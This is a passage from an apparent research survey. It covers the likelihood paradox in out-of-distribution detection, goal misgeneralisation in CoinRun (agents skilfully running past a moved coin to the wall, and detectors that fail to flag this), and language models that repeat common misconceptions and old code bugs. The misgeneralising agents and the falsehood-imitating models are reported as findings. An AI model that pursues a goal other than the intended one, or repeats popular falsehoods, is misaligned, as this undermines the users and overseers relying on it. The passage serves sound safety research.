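$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian and the $\alpha$ values depend on the trained weights. Since squares cannot be negative, no amount of training can reverse the sign. Making images greyer, which shrinks their variance, did raise their likelihood.

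The same approximation can be used to test whether the choice of prior, the simple distribution $p_Z$, causes the problem. The formula depends on the prior through the second derivative of the prior's log density. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace or logistic distribution would change nothing, because this derivative is negative for any log-concave density. This is true of the logistic, but the log density of a Laplace distribution is two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero away from the peak and the formula predicts no gap, which would still not help a detector. The volume term accounts for most of the gap in an ordinary Glow, but a Glow trained with a constant volume term as a check also rated the house numbers as more likely than its training pictures.

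Variance looks like a much weaker explanation after an experiment in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026). Kim and Yoon added faint random noise to the house numbers before scoring them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, almost every noisy house number scored below the photographs. Noise that faint closes only about a hundredth of the variance gap between the two datasets. The variance formula covers only constant-volume flows, so this result does not refute it, but something other than overall variance must explain an ordinary Glow's scores.

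Faint noise spoils the smoothness of an image, since neighbouring pixels no longer predict each other closely. This fits the explanation in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020), which shows that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels that are not specific to the training images. A flow that has learned from photographs that the next pixel is probably a similar colour will give a high likelihood to a picture of a house number, which has large plain areas. The study is about flows, so it does not directly explain why PixelCNN and the autoencoder fail, but Kamkari and colleagues suspect that other models learn the same local features.

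*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) puts simplicity into a formula. Let $P$ be the distribution of the photographs, $Q$ that of the house numbers, and $P_\theta$ the model. Write $H$ for entropy and $D_{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)$ for the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far $Q$ departs from the model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D_{KL}(Q\|P_\theta) - D_{KL}(P\|P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

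The left side is the average lead of the familiar images, which should be positive. If the photographs have much more entropy than the house numbers, $H(Q) - H(P)$ is a large negative number and can make the lead negative. Swapping the datasets flips the sign of this difference, which is why a model trained on house numbers correctly rates photographs as less likely. Faint noise matters so much because it sharply raises the entropy of very smooth images.

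But the equation is an identity that holds for any model and any two datasets, so entropy cannot be the complete cause. The result also depends on $D_{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)$, which is large when the model gives house numbers low density. If CIFAR-10's distribution contains no house numbers, a perfect model would give them zero density, this term would be infinite, and no difference in entropy could outweigh it.

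*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) therefore attributes the paradox to *misestimation*, meaning that the model's density is wrong at house numbers. Such errors are easy to miss. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that researchers usually choose between models by their likelihood on held-out data from the training distribution, which gives no information about the density elsewhere. It also gives a small example in which a badly fitting bell curve peaks at a value that hardly ever occurs, as the single curve did for the warehouse's envelopes and boxes.

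Kamkari and colleagues show how a model can be this wrong and still fit its training data well. In a three-dimensional example, nearly all the probability lies in a flat disc with a width of 1 and a thickness of 0.0001. Far away, a needle with a length of 1 and a thickness of 0.0001 in both other directions holds a thousandth of the probability, so only one sample in a thousand comes from it. The needle has so little volume that the density at its centre is still about ten times that of the disc. A thinner needle could have the same density with far less probability. If the real data all lie in the disc, the needle lowers the model's average log-likelihood by about 0.001 nats, which no ordinary test would detect.

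In this account, simple images occupy a narrow region of high density that holds little probability, because they vary in fewer independent ways than complicated ones. This also explains why the paradox occurs only when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. If the model assigned high density to a region with more dimensions than the training data, that region would hold a lot of probability and the model would generate images from it, which it does not. The account does not explain on its own why the high density falls on images of house numbers, but the work of Kirichenko and colleagues helps explain this.

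These explanations are more compatible than they are sometimes made out to be. Local pixel correlations account for where the model misplaces density, thin regions for why training tolerates the error, and entropy for which pairs of datasets are affected. The real disagreement is over whether a correct model could show the paradox, as the typical-set conjecture holds, or whether the paradox comes from misestimated density. Different models give conflicting results, which favours misestimation. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some energy-based models, another type of density model, give these unfamiliar images lower likelihood, although its own experiments suggest that their densities can be inaccurate for these images too. Kim and Yoon, using a newer flow called ResFlow, found that clothes usually scored above handwritten digits, the opposite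 of the original result with Glow, though they also resized the images.

### Why a perfect density would not settle it

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that likelihood would be an unreliable test for unfamiliar inputs even with a perfect model, because density depends on the coordinates engineers happen to use to record the data.

Suppose, for example, that every parcel in a warehouse is a cube with a side $s$ of up to 1 m, and that larger cubes are more common, so that the true density of the side length is $p(s) = 2s$. One engineer records the side, another the area of a face ($s^2$), and a third the volume ($s^3$). Each number determines the other two, so all three engineers have the same information. The density in a new coordinate is the old density divided by the rate at which the new coordinate changes with the old one, which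 gives $2s/2s = 1$ for area and $2s/3s^2 = 2/(3s)$ for volume.

| Recorded as | Density of a 0.2 m cube | Density of a 0.8 m cube | What a 1% threshold flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.40 | 1.60 | Cubes under 0.1 m |
| Area | 1.00 | 1.00 | Nothing in particular |
| Volume | 3.33 | 0.83 | Cubes over 0.995 m |

All three densities are correct, but they differ on which parcels are unusual. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of points, some change of coordinates makes the true density produce that ranking. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test has the same problem, because every point passes in coordinates that make the density uniform, as area does here.

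Coordinates for images are just as arbitrary. An image file stores values produced by a lens, a sensor and some processing software, and nobody chose these to make probability density match human judgments of which pictures are odd.

The argument fails if unfamiliar images have a true density of exactly zero. A change of coordinates multiplies the density by a positive number, so zero stays zero, and a perfect model would identify these images in any coordinates. Zhang and colleagues assume that the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap, which implies zero density for the unfamiliar ones. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, because even slight Gaussian noise spreads some probability over every possible image. They also note that anomalies can come from the training distribution itself. This seems the more useful assumption for safety, where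 an alarm is often meant to catch rare but genuine events.

### Repairs, and where each one breaks

One remedy is to divide the density by a second, *background* density. A change of coordinates changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the parcel example, if all side lengths are equally likely under the background density, the ratio is 0.4 for the small cube and 1.6 for the large one, however the engineers record size. Likelihood-ratio methods score images this way, using a second model for the background, trained for example on corrupted copies of the training images. Choosing a background means guessing what anomalies look like, and the method fails when the guess is bad.

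Complexity correction compresses each image with an ordinary format such as PNG and uses the file size to offset the higher likelihood that the model tends to give simple images. Le Lan and Dinh treat this as another density ratio, with the compressor as the background model. The typicality test flags images whose likelihood is too far above or below the average.

Kim and Yoon compared these repairs on the same flow, ResFlow. They measured the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen familiar image as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Each column heading lists the training set first.

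| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CelebA / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Typicality | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
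| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each of the older fixes helps a model trained on CIFAR-10 recognize house numbers as unfamiliar, but does worse than chance on at least one other pair of datasets. The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction perform poorly on the digits-and-clothes pair, which plain likelihood handles well. An engineer who does not know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect cannot tell which method to use.

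Kim and Yoon's own method adds noise to every test image before the flow scores it, and adds more noise the less the image resembles the training set. A separate network, trained on ImageNet, measures the resemblance. The results are excellent, but the last row shows that they come from the resemblance score, which works slightly better without the flow. In a further test, the researchers replaced each image with pure noise of the chosen strength, and the results barely changed. They conclude that a flow's likelihood depends mainly on entropy rather than on what an image shows. They do not claim that their method beats the resemblance score alone on these pairs, though the flow did help when they deliberately weakened that score.

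To catch unfamiliar images that the model rates as likely, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the *local intrinsic dimension* at each image, roughly the number of independent directions in which it could change while staying where the model's density is high. An image passes only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. Images of house numbers fail because their local dimension is too low. The method needs no second model and matches or beats the best earlier methods built on the same density models. However, it assumes that the model gives unfamiliar images high density only in regions of low local dimension. An unfamiliar image with high density and as many local dimensions as the training images would pass both checks. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also uses local information from a density model. It splits a continuous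 flow, which transforms images gradually instead of in separate layers, into smaller flows. This might expose inconsistencies that a single overall score averages out.

### Why batches are easier than single images

The original typicality test judges a batch of $M$ images together. It averages $-\log p(x)$ over the batch and flags it if the average is too far from the value for the training set. Nalisnick and colleagues repeatedly drew batches from held-out familiar images and set the cut-off so that about 1% of these batches would be flagged. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones.

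Averaging scores over a batch cancels much of the variation between images. Suppose unfamiliar images score one standard deviation away from familiar ones on average. A test on single images with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 6% of them. The average of 25 scores varies only a fifth as much, so the same shift is five standard deviations, and a test with the same false-alarm rate would catch about 99% of unfamiliar batches.

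Larger batches cannot help if the unfamiliar images score the same as the training images. A Glow trained on celebrity faces gives CIFAR-10 photographs scores that overlap almost completely with those of the faces. A PixelCNN trained on clothes gives typical scores to NotMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts, and the test flagged only 1% of those batches at every size, no more than chance. With an autoencoder trained on the same clothes, the test flagged 99% of batches of two letters. Even with 150 images per batch, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs much like CIFAR-10.

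Batch tests are also less practical for a robot or a car, which usually has to decide about the image in front of it. One strange image among 24 ordinary ones moves the batch average by only a twenty-fifth of its own deviation. Batch tests suit less urgent questions, such as whether a hospital's new scanner produces images unlike the old one's.

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detect unfamiliar inputs using probabilistic circuits, density models that combine simple distributions through sums and products. These circuits can compute exactly many quantities that other models must estimate. The test compares likelihoods at many points inside the circuit, each covering a subset of the variables, instead of using only the final score. On five tabular datasets, with a false-alarm target of 5%, it caught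 4% of unfamiliar cases when checking them one at a time, too few to be useful. It caught 72% of unfamiliar batches of ten and 99% of batches of a hundred.

False alarms rose too. On batches of 1,000 familiar cases, the new test raised an alarm 18% of the time and the typicality test 75%. On full-resolution images of handwritten digits, the new test's false-alarm rate reached 82%. No density model fits its data exactly, and a big enough batch reveals the misfit. The test then correctly detects that the batch differs from the model, but the engineers wanted to know whether the batch differs from the training data.

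### Detectors that do not use density

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither a trained classifier's uncertainty nor an image's distance from the training images in the classifier's internal features is the right replacement for density, even though similarity did so well in Kim and Yoon's comparison. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image, such as a blurred photograph of something that might be a cat or a dog. If it has learned to recognise horses by their shape, it can also be certain of its label for a zebra, even though zebras are unfamiliar to it. Distance is unreliable too, because a familiar image can have unusual features and an unfamiliar one can have ordinary features.

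Li and colleagues call the resulting errors irreducible. They find that the mismatch remains even with larger models, more data, better uncertainty estimates and training on outliers, and that density models have fundamental limits of their own. Classifier-based detectors can still be useful, as the near-perfect result in the last row of Kim and Yoon's table shows. But house numbers and photographs are easy to tell apart by their features, so success on such pairs is weak evidence of success on harder ones.

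### Tables of numbers mostly escape

The paradox is largely a problem with images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on all 47 tabular datasets in a standard anomaly-detection benchmark, using uncorrected likelihood. The flow averaged 0.86 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, better than any of 13 other methods. It fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, about yeast, where it scored 0.47 and most of the other methods also fell below 0.5.

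The paper also reports that no dataset met its formal definition of the paradox, but this is weaker evidence than the scores. The definition requires most rivals to beat the flow and every win to exceed a set margin. The smallest margin used in the main analysis was 0.3, while the largest lead any rival had on any dataset was 0.17.

Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a small entropy gap in each dimension adds up over thousands of them. Second, columns in a table tend to be less closely related than neighbouring pixels. The researchers estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 11 independent ways, or 0.4% of their 3,072 dimensions, compared with 39% to 81% for the tables they list.

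They tested the effect of dimension directly by reducing images to fewer and fewer components. With a flow trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the score rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. The increase supports the explanation, but 0.35 is still worse than guessing, so dimension can only be part of the cause. The kind of feature matters as well. When a pretrained network first summarised each image or text as a list of numbers, the same flow beat the other deep-learning methods on nine of ten datasets.

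This is some reassurance for robots whose states are short lists of joint angles and speeds. It offers little to robots that see through cameras or agents that act on screen images, unless the density model works on a summary of the image. In that case, anything the summary leaves out cannot affect the score.

### What a detector can learn in principle

All the repairs assume something about the unfamiliar inputs, either that they are simpler, that they are thinner, or that they resemble some background. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee to do better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. Roughly, this is because any detector has to accept some inputs, and there is always another distribution that produces mostly those, whether by accident or because an attacker has looked for them.

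Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study the same limit using probably approximately correct learning theory, which concerns whether enough training examples will, with high probability, bring a learner close to the best achievable result. They identify a necessary condition for OOD detection to be learnable in this sense, and prove that in several settings such detection is not learnable. They add that some assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice. For example, a detector that has to separate factory parts from a limited range of foreign objects has a much narrower task than one that must recognise anything new.

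*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability. The strict definition requires a single number of training examples that is enough for every possible distribution. If the number may vary with the distribution, OOD detection becomes learnable in several cases where it previously was not. However, engineers cannot work out in advance how many examples they need in these cases without knowing something about the unfamiliar inputs, which they have not yet seen.

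## A game-playing agent whose goal has moved without the screen looking unusual

The high-scoring house numbers in the image experiments differed from the training photographs in almost every pixel, but in the video game CoinRun, changing a few pixels is enough to make a skilled agent fail. The agent starts at the left end of a level, jumps over gaps and walls, and avoids enemies. It earns points only by touching a coin, which gives it 10 points and ends the level. Software generates a new layout for each level, so memorising one route does not help.

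In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still cleared the gaps and dodged the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the wall.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Under new conditions, an agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. They argue that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

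Their formal definition compares two explanations of a recorded run $\tau$. One treats the player as an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, the other as a device following some fixed rule $d$. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by a prior $\eta$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the run $\tau$ is, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation, or $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. In a small grid world, a run that headed for the goal's old position was millions of times more probable under the agent explanation. A run by a player that had only memorised its moves fitted the device explanation better. The sums are too large to compute for a game like CoinRun, so the researchers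 judged the goal from behaviour instead.

One test made the end wall permeable to see whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Its *critic*, the part that estimates future reward, had learned something different, since its estimates peaked just before the wall. Adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference to those estimates across 950 images.

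Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The training data do not determine the correct answer, as with the vase in front of Plaut's coffee robot.

Scores alone can hide the problem, because a moved coin often lies on the agent's path. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels picked up the moved coin 59% of the time, only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.5%). The first agent's behaviour confirmed that it was not looking for the coin.

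### Handing the controls to a mentor

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun to test whether an agent would ask for help when the coin had moved. At each step the agent could act for itself or let a mentor choose the action. The paper tested five measures of the agent's confidence in its next action, as well as Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point and flags inputs that land far from it.

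Asking for help consistently improved performance. But the methods based on the agent's internal state triggered requests mostly at the wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Asking at randomly chosen steps worked at least as well as any of the methods.

A follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises in the research agenda, gave the mentor control for the rest of the level after a single request. It measured the average return (the points earned per level) and how often the agent asked. The comparison was with an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over. If such an agent asks with probability $p$, its expected return is

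$$(1-p)\,J_{\text{agent}} + p\,J_{\text{mentor}}$$

where each $J$ is the average return of one player alone. This is a straight line from never asking to always asking, and a method is useful only if it scores above the line.

| Method | When the agent asks for help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timed heuristic | With the same small probability at every step | One of the two best |
| MaxProb | When its most probable action has a low probability | One of the two best |
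| MaxLogit | When the network's raw score for its top action is low | Behind the two best |
| Ensemble | When separately trained models disagree | No better than random |
| Image SVDD | When the screen is far from the training screens | No better than random |
| Latent SVDD | When the agent's internal features are far from those in training | No better than random |

Plaut describes even the best results as moderate. There was also little room for improvement, since returns in the graph range from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10. Even an agent that never asks therefore gets the coin in roughly four out of five levels, presumably often by accident.

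### Why the detectors miss the coin

Plaut hypothesizes that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than OOD detectors are usually built to find. A simplified calculation shows how much the object's size could matter. Suppose a screen has 4,096 pixels, the coin covers 25 of them, and a detector adds up an unfamiliarity score for every pixel. If the pixel scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 64. A misplaced coin that raises each of its 25 scores by 1 moves the total by only 0.39 standard deviations. At a threshold with 1% false alarms, the detector would catch fewer than 3% of such screens.

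Now suppose the coin stays at the wall but the background changes colour slightly, raising every pixel's score by 0.1. The total rises by 6.4 standard deviations and the alarm almost always sounds, although the agent's task is the same. A score summed over the whole screen measures how much of the picture has changed, but the agent's success depends on which part changed.

The coin is also a familiar object, because every training level contained one. Only its surroundings are new. The agent first sees a coin with no wall beside it, and later a wall with no coin. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, even the surroundings stay familiar. The agent earns points by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests,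 it still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

Deep SVDD has a related weakness, although it does not add up pixel scores. Its training pulls all familiar screens towards one point, whether or not a coin is in view, so the network probably learns to ignore the coin.

Detectors that use the agent's own features face a stricter limit. If two screens $x$ and $x'$ differ only in the coin and the agent computes the same features for both, so that $\phi(x)=\phi(x')$, then any score computed from those features is also the same for both. Trinh and colleagues found evidence that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, which is consistent with the critic's insensitivity to it. If so, a more sophisticated detector using the same features would also fail.

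This is a concrete case of the encoding problem in Plaut's theory. Local generalization is the assumption that an action that was safe in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. A screen with a coin on a ledge is very close in pixels to the same screen without it, yet running past the ledge is right only when the coin is absent. The assumption could be useful here only with an encoding that gives the coin's position far more weight than its size on the screen would suggest. Plaut leaves open whether standard detectors in effect compute similarity in a suitable encoding, but the ones tested in CoinRun apparently do not.

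### Why waiting works in this game

The timed heuristic does not depend on what is on the screen. If the agent asks for help with probability $q$ at each step, the chance that it has asked by step $t$ is $1-(1-q)^t$, so it is more likely to get help in long levels. In CoinRun, long levels tend to be ones where the agent has missed the coin and is stuck at the wall.

Suppose the agent happens to touch the coin within 60 steps in 80 of 100 levels, and stands at the wall until step 500 in the other 20. With $q$ at 0.5%, it asks for help in 26% of the short levels and 92% of the long ones, or 39% of all levels. If it instead asked in a random 39% of levels, it would get help in only 39% of the levels where it was stuck.

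This advantage depends on the wall being harmless. If touching the wall killed the agent at step 60, it would have asked in time in only 26% of those levels, the same rate as in the levels where it needed no help. Plaut accepts that the heuristic works only because the wrong goal is neutral in CoinRun, and suggests a version of the game in which reaching that goal is fatal.

In an experiment that DeepMind (2022) describes, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert player. When the researchers replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points. The wrong goal was already doing harm during play, so waiting to see whether the agent finished the task would have meant losing more points.

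MaxProb may depend on the same luck. In the 2024 experiment, the confidence measures mostly led the agent to ask for help at the wall. Training levels ended there, so an agent still standing at the wall is in a situation it has rarely or never met. Its confidence could drop for that reason, even if it isn't responding to the coin at all.

A detector can look good simply because its output rises as a run goes on. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with faults that began a third of the way through each run. One detector, which measures how quickly similar runs diverge, scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but its output also rose late in runs without faults. When the researchers compared faulty and fault-free runs at the same time steps, its score fell to 0.54. For CoinRun, the timed heuristic is therefore a better baseline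 than a random choice at the start of the level, and no detector in Czempin and colleagues' study clearly beats that heuristic.

### Other detectors, thresholds and games

Czempin and colleagues varied each method's threshold and plotted the whole range, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain the CoinRun result. The choice of game is a bigger limitation. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest to a broad test. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent was penalized for using the mentor and could take back control. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking the mentor at random did surprisingly well. Methods based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments.

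These environments included CoinRun, but the researchers changed the difficulty of the levels instead of moving the coin. The study shows that Deep SVDD is often a poor guide to when an agent needs help, but because the coin wasn't moved, it doesn't show how often any detector would flag a changed goal.

It also gives some evidence on whether better features could help. To estimate an upper bound, Danesh and colleagues trained a help-requesting policy directly on the test levels, with the mentor available and a reward for good decisions. This policy did substantially better than the existing methods in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15, it did better when its input included the raw observations than when it had only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The observations evidently contain useful information that the agent's features lack, but the policy learned to use it from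 rewards on the test levels, which engineers would not have before release.

Mittag and colleagues' lander shows that detectors can miss important changes even without thousands of irrelevant pixels. Eight numbers describe the lander's state, including its position, speed and tilt. The best detectors scored 0.999 on noisy sensors, but only 0.70 when the readings arrived a few steps late. A late reading describes an ordinary state that the lander was in moments earlier, so its density score gives no basis for flagging it.

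The hardest fault to detect changed the lander's motion only when it fired its main engine. The best detector for this fault scored 0.64, and at its own threshold it never raised an alarm before the run ended. None of the nine faults moved the landing pad, so this benchmark does not test for a changed goal either. Large disturbances are much easier to detect. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports a perfect score for a detector that separates ordinary actions from actions with a lot of added noise.

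### If the engineers know what the goal is

In CoinRun, a detector designed around the coin could easily spot the change by measuring the distance from the coin to the end wall, which is almost constant in training and varies widely once the coin moves. But engineers who knew to measure that distance could also vary it during training, which would fix the agent itself. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

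A little variety in where a target appears does not always stop an agent from relying on location. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues widened the corner region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Another approach is to inspect the agent for the wrong goal instead of checking for unusual screens. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees and uses them to look for goal misgeneralisation in a grid world where the target was always in the same corner during training. People can read a tree's rules and check whether they refer to the target or only to the corner.

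ACE, the agent in the *CoinRun* paper, kept learning on levels with moved coins but received no information about reward there. It went back for the coin in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck at the wall. This method requires examples of the changed levels, but engineers do not have to name the coin in advance.

All these experiments use games or small simulations, where researchers control what the agent sees in training. In February 2026, Plaut knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralisation in language models. One obstacle is deciding what counts as out-of-distribution for a model whose training data are enormous and mostly unpublished.

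## Code assistants that repeat common programming flaws

A language model can also fail on familiar questions, because the text it learns from often contains the wrong answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that has high likelihood under the training distribution. For example, when the researchers asked the largest GPT-3 model what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

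They distinguish these errors from errors caused by learning too little. GPT-3 multiplied 1241 by 123 and got 14,812 (the answer is 152,643), but no popular belief explains that mistake, and a model that had learned multiplication better would not make it. The wrong birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' proof also come from having too little to learn from. The superstition about mirrors, however, is common in the training text, so a score that rates it as familiar is correct. The measurement premise therefore holds, but the harmlessness premise fails.

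### Why a better fit should produce more falsehoods

Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text it sees. Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer some question give a false answer and 30% give the true one. If the model gives the false answer a probability of $q$, its average loss in nats is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

A poorly fitted model with $q = 0.4$ has a loss of 0.79. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when $q = 0.7$, so training pushes the model towards the falsehood. Its answers can change even more, because Lin and colleagues had the models always continue with the most likely word. If the answer is a single word, raising $q$ from 0.4 to 0.7 takes the model from never giving the false answer to always giving it.

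TruthfulQA tested whether language models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

The researchers kept 437 of the questions because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, which could have selected for odd weaknesses of that model. But GPT-Neo/J, which played no part in the selection, showed the same trend. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tests.

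The prediction applies to models that learn only by imitating text. Lin and colleagues expected other kinds of training to help, and in an appendix they report better scores for newer models such as InstructGPT, which learned from human feedback, and WebGPT, which could also search the web. Both still scored well below humans. Code provides another test of the prediction, because researchers can count how often a model writes a known mistake and how often it writes the correction.

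### Bugs that score as well as their fixes

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tested code models at places where a programmer had once made a one-line mistake. They started with 63,923 such bugs from 1,000 popular Java projects and kept 16,899 after removing duplicates and cases where the fix changed anything else. For each bug, they gave a model the code that came before it and compared the model's continuation with the known bug and the known fix. The models included OpenAI's Codex, which powered early versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and the PolyCoder and CodeGen families. All are now long out of date.

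In places where programmers had made a bug, the largest Codex model wrote the same bug 4,452 times, the fix 2,267 times (13% of cases), and something else 10,180 times. Bugs of this type occur only about once in 1,600 lines, and the test included only places where a person had already made one, so the roughly two-to-one ratio of bugs to fixes does not describe ordinary use.

The researchers also compared how "natural" the completions were, meaning how likely they were under the model. Completions that matched the bug and completions that matched the fix had almost the same likelihood. The difference was statistically significant, but with thousands of cases, even a difference too small to be useful can be significant. Completions that matched neither were less likely.

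A likelihood threshold therefore cannot separate the bugs from the fixes. If $S$ is a completion's score and the threshold is $c$, the ratio of bugs to fixes among the completions that pass is

$$\frac{4452}{2267}\times\frac{P(S\ge c \mid \text{bug})}{P(S\ge c \mid \text{fix})}$$

When the two groups have the same distribution of scores, the second fraction is 1 for every $c$. A threshold that passes 80% of each group lets through about 3,562 bugs and 1,814 fixes, which is still 1.96 bugs per fix. A stricter threshold would reduce both numbers in the same proportion.

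The threshold would still catch unusual mistakes. The researchers checked 401 of the completions that matched neither version and judged 90% of them wrong. These were the less likely completions, so a threshold would remove many of them. Among the natural-looking lines that remained, bugs would outnumber fixes two to one.

Larger models did better, though not by writing fewer of the bugs:

| Model | Bugs written | Fixes written | Bugs per fix |
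|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, smallest | 3,429 | 1,635 | 2.10 |
| PolyCoder, largest | 3,924 | 2,096 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen, smallest | 3,709 | 1,911 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen, largest | 4,299 | 3,296 | 1.30 |
| Codex, smaller | 3,775 | 1,833 | 2.06 |
| Codex, larger | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |

As CodeGen grew from 350 million to 16 billion parameters, it wrote 16% more of the known bugs and 72% more of the known fixes. The number of these bugs rose with model size in all three families, as Lin and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect, but the number of fixes rose faster. A model that fits the data better evidently learns more about correct code as well as common mistakes.

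### Exact copies of old bugs

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, repeated this kind of test with seven models, including GPT-4o, on 546 bugs from a standard Java collection. In one bug, a programmer needed the outline of a shape called `p2` but typed `p1`, the name of the other shape, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. On average, each model wrote 151 lines closer to the fix and 149 closer to the bug. The researchers compared only the text and did not run the code, so some of the near matches may be misclassified.

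The paper's main result is that 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, although its own counts add up to 415 of 1,043, or 40%. The share varied widely between models, from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o.

Such a high share of exact copies suggests that GPT-4o had memorised these well-known bugs. The researchers also tested it on newer bugs, from 2021 to 2023, which were less likely to be in its training data. Only 21% of its buggy lines in that test were exact copies, but it still wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones. Memorisation may therefore explain the exact copies but not why the model made so many mistakes.

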